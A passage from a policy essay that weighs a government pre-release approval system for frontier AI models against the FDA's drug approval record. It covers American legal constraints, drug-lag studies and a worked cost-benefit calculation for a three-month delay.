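Regular inspections would help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not they were about to release them. A regulator could make such assessments compulsory and, on finding a serious problem, order the company to restrict internal use of the model.

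### What American law would allow

Congress would have to create the gate, because an agency has only the powers that statutes give it. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that approval of AI models would need a new law for this reason. They also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI, so Congress might have to let the agency update its tests without going through rule-making each time.

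The law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by opponents of approval, argues that requiring developers to get permission for a tool that generates speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

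The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court found that the program's source code was protected speech, and an appeals panel later agreed. But the panel's decision isn't binding, and it didn't settle whether code that only machines read is protected.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with the model, but not its weights. Courts haven't settled these questions. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech.

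Even if models get some First Amendment protection, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set conditions for a state board that approved films. The board had to decide quickly, and to ban a film it had to go to court itself and prove its case. Applying all these conditions to AI would make the gate quite unlike the FDA's, because the government would have to show that a model was dangerous. A law that dealt only with hazards such as cyberattacks, and not with a model's opinions, would have a better chance of avoiding these conditions.

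Due process is a smaller obstacle. The government must generally give people fair notice and a hearing before it takes away something they are legally entitled to. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to release its model. A company that already has approval would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one still waiting for it. Giving developers written reasons and a prompt hearing, as California does for driverless-car companies, would resolve most of the difficulty.

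The fourth premise is therefore false today. A new law could make it largely true for hosted models that serve American customers, but not for weights that someone publishes abroad.

### What drug approval costs

The fifth premise is that the harm averted exceeds the losses from delay. Drugs provide the most evidence, though critics often blame the FDA for more of the delay than it causes. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites an estimate that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, and contrasts this with AI models that are released and superseded in 10 to 15 months. But most of those years are spent on research and trials. In a 2021 analysis by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval, of which the FDA's review took only 1.3.

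RAND researchers estimated in 2025 that a new drug costs a median of $708 million to develop, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. The mean was higher, at $1.3 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Deloitte, a consultancy, put the 2024 average for the largest drug companies at $2.2 billion. The FDA's fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, less than 1% of even the lowest of these estimates. Companies would run some trials without a regulator, so not all of the development cost should be counted as a cost of approval.

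### Drugs that arrived late

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 drug law. The number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half. Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs were mainly useless, and estimated that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines would have.

The same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the new drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. People came to call this the "drug lag".

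Beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, are the standard example of the effects of delayed approval. The FDA approved the first one in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. Wardell estimated that another, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. The FDA's caution may have led to thousands of deaths by delaying beta blockers, but it also protected Americans from practolol.

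Other evidence weakens Peltzman's case. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, so the American law can't explain the whole decline. And by 1984, a government review had found that 1,051 of 3,443 products sold before 1962 were ineffective.

Much of the drug lag later disappeared, even though drugs still needed FDA approval. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that nearly two-thirds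 of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe over the previous decade had reached Americans first.

Approval can also help good products sell, because doctors who can't tell which new treatments work may avoid all of them. Grennan and Town (2020) studied stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, which needed much more testing before sale in the United States than in Europe. The extra testing delayed new stents but gave doctors more information about them. The researchers estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance between delay and information, and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

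None of these studies is about AI, and the stent result comes from one kind of device whose benefits doctors can measure. But they show that the losses from requiring approval depend heavily on how much evidence the regulator demands and how quickly it decides.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper can release a harmful product or withhold a good one.

| | Releasing a harmful product | Withholding a good one |
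|---|---|---|
| Drug example | Vioxx | Beta blockers in the United States |
| Possible AI example | A model that helps criminals break into hospitals | A model that would have helped hospitals fix their software first |
| Who is likely to notice | Victims, journalists and courts | Researchers, often years later |
| What the gatekeeper can do | Withdraw the product, perhaps too late | Approve it, perhaps too late |

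People rarely know that a drug they never received would have saved them, so regulators get less blame for withholding a good product than for approving a bad one. Developers have the opposite incentive, because they lose revenue during a delay and other people bear some of the harm from a bad release.

The right balance between delay and risk depends on the product. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that trials for advanced pancreatic cancer should accept a roughly one in four chance that a useless drug will appear to work, instead of the usual one in 40, because these patients have so little to lose. An AI regulator would likewise need to weigh how much a particular model could help against how much harm it could do.

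### When a three-month delay is worth it

Suppose a new model would produce $2 billion of benefits in three months, beyond what people already get from existing models. Call this benefit B. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw, H the harm if the flaw reaches the public, and q the chance that a three-month trial finds the flaw and the developer fixes it. The delay is worth its cost if:

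p × q × H > B

Suppose the trial would catch half of such flaws, so q is 0.5. If p is 5% and H is $10 billion, the trial prevents an average of $250 million of harm (0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion), much less than the $2 billion it costs. If H is $200 billion, the trial prevents an average of $5 billion of harm, well over its cost.

| Harm if the flaw reaches the public | Chance of a flaw that justifies the delay |
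|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | Above 40% |
| $50 billion | Above 8% |
| $200 billion | Above 2% |
| $1 trillion | Above 0.4% |

Competition can weaken the case for delay. Suppose a foreign company soon publishes a model with the same flaw, so the delay prevents only a third of the harm. The chances of a flaw needed to justify the delay, shown in the table, then triple. For a possible harm of $200 billion, the chance must be above 6%.

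The regulator will also turn back some good models by mistake. If it sends one good model in ten back for another three months, the average cost rises from $2 billion to about $2.2 billion. Most of that cost comes from making every model wait, so exempting low-risk models could save more than eliminating these mistakes.

The numbers are invented, but the method shows what a regulator would need to know. A three-month wait is much easier to justify for a model with a 5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster than for one that is slightly better at writing emails. For a possible $1 trillion disaster, the case for waiting depends on whether the chance is nearer 0.1% or 1%, and no existing test can reliably distinguish the two. So the fifth premise is probably true for some frontier models and false for others, and regulators will sometimes struggle to know which.

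### The critics' case and possible remedies

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a drug, because the same model can help doctors read scans, scientists find drugs and companies fix software. Supporters of pre-release review can reply that existing models remain available in the meantime, and that a fixed deadline would limit the delay. The regulator could also give provisional approval, letting a limited number of people use the model while studies continue.

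Deadlines also carry risks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. If an AI regulator ran out of time, extending the capped release for a few weeks would be safer than approving the model for everyone.

Critics also warn that approval protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and wait out long delays. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a similar danger in the voluntary federal framework of 2026, because the leading developers helped write its rules and could gain from controlling who gets early access. Drug regulation also gives some reason for concern, since company fees fund about two-thirds of the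 FDA's drug programme.

Supporters' best answer is to exempt small developers whose models are well below the frontier. The exemption would need to test capability as well as revenue, because a small company can build a dangerous model by modifying someone else's weights. The regulator could also provide free testing and waive fees, as the FDA does for a small company's first drug application. These measures would protect most start-ups from the paperwork, but those that build products on a frontier model would still have to wait for the regulator to approve that model.

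The most troubling objection is that a government could use its power to block models for political ends. Loesel warns that it could start by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and later demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. In China, officials began withholding approval until models satisfied them on "core socialist values" as well as safety. Loesel would keep testing voluntary, which avoids this danger but leaves developers free to ignore the results.

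Congress could reduce the danger of political pressure by listing the hazards that justify a refusal and forbidding officials to consider the political slant of a model's answers. It could also require officials to publish their reasons and let developers appeal to a court. Officials would then have less room to apply such pressure than in 2026, when they restricted models without a published standard. But a developer with a release due next month may change its model's answers rather than spend a year winning a lawsuit, so the court would need a deadline too.
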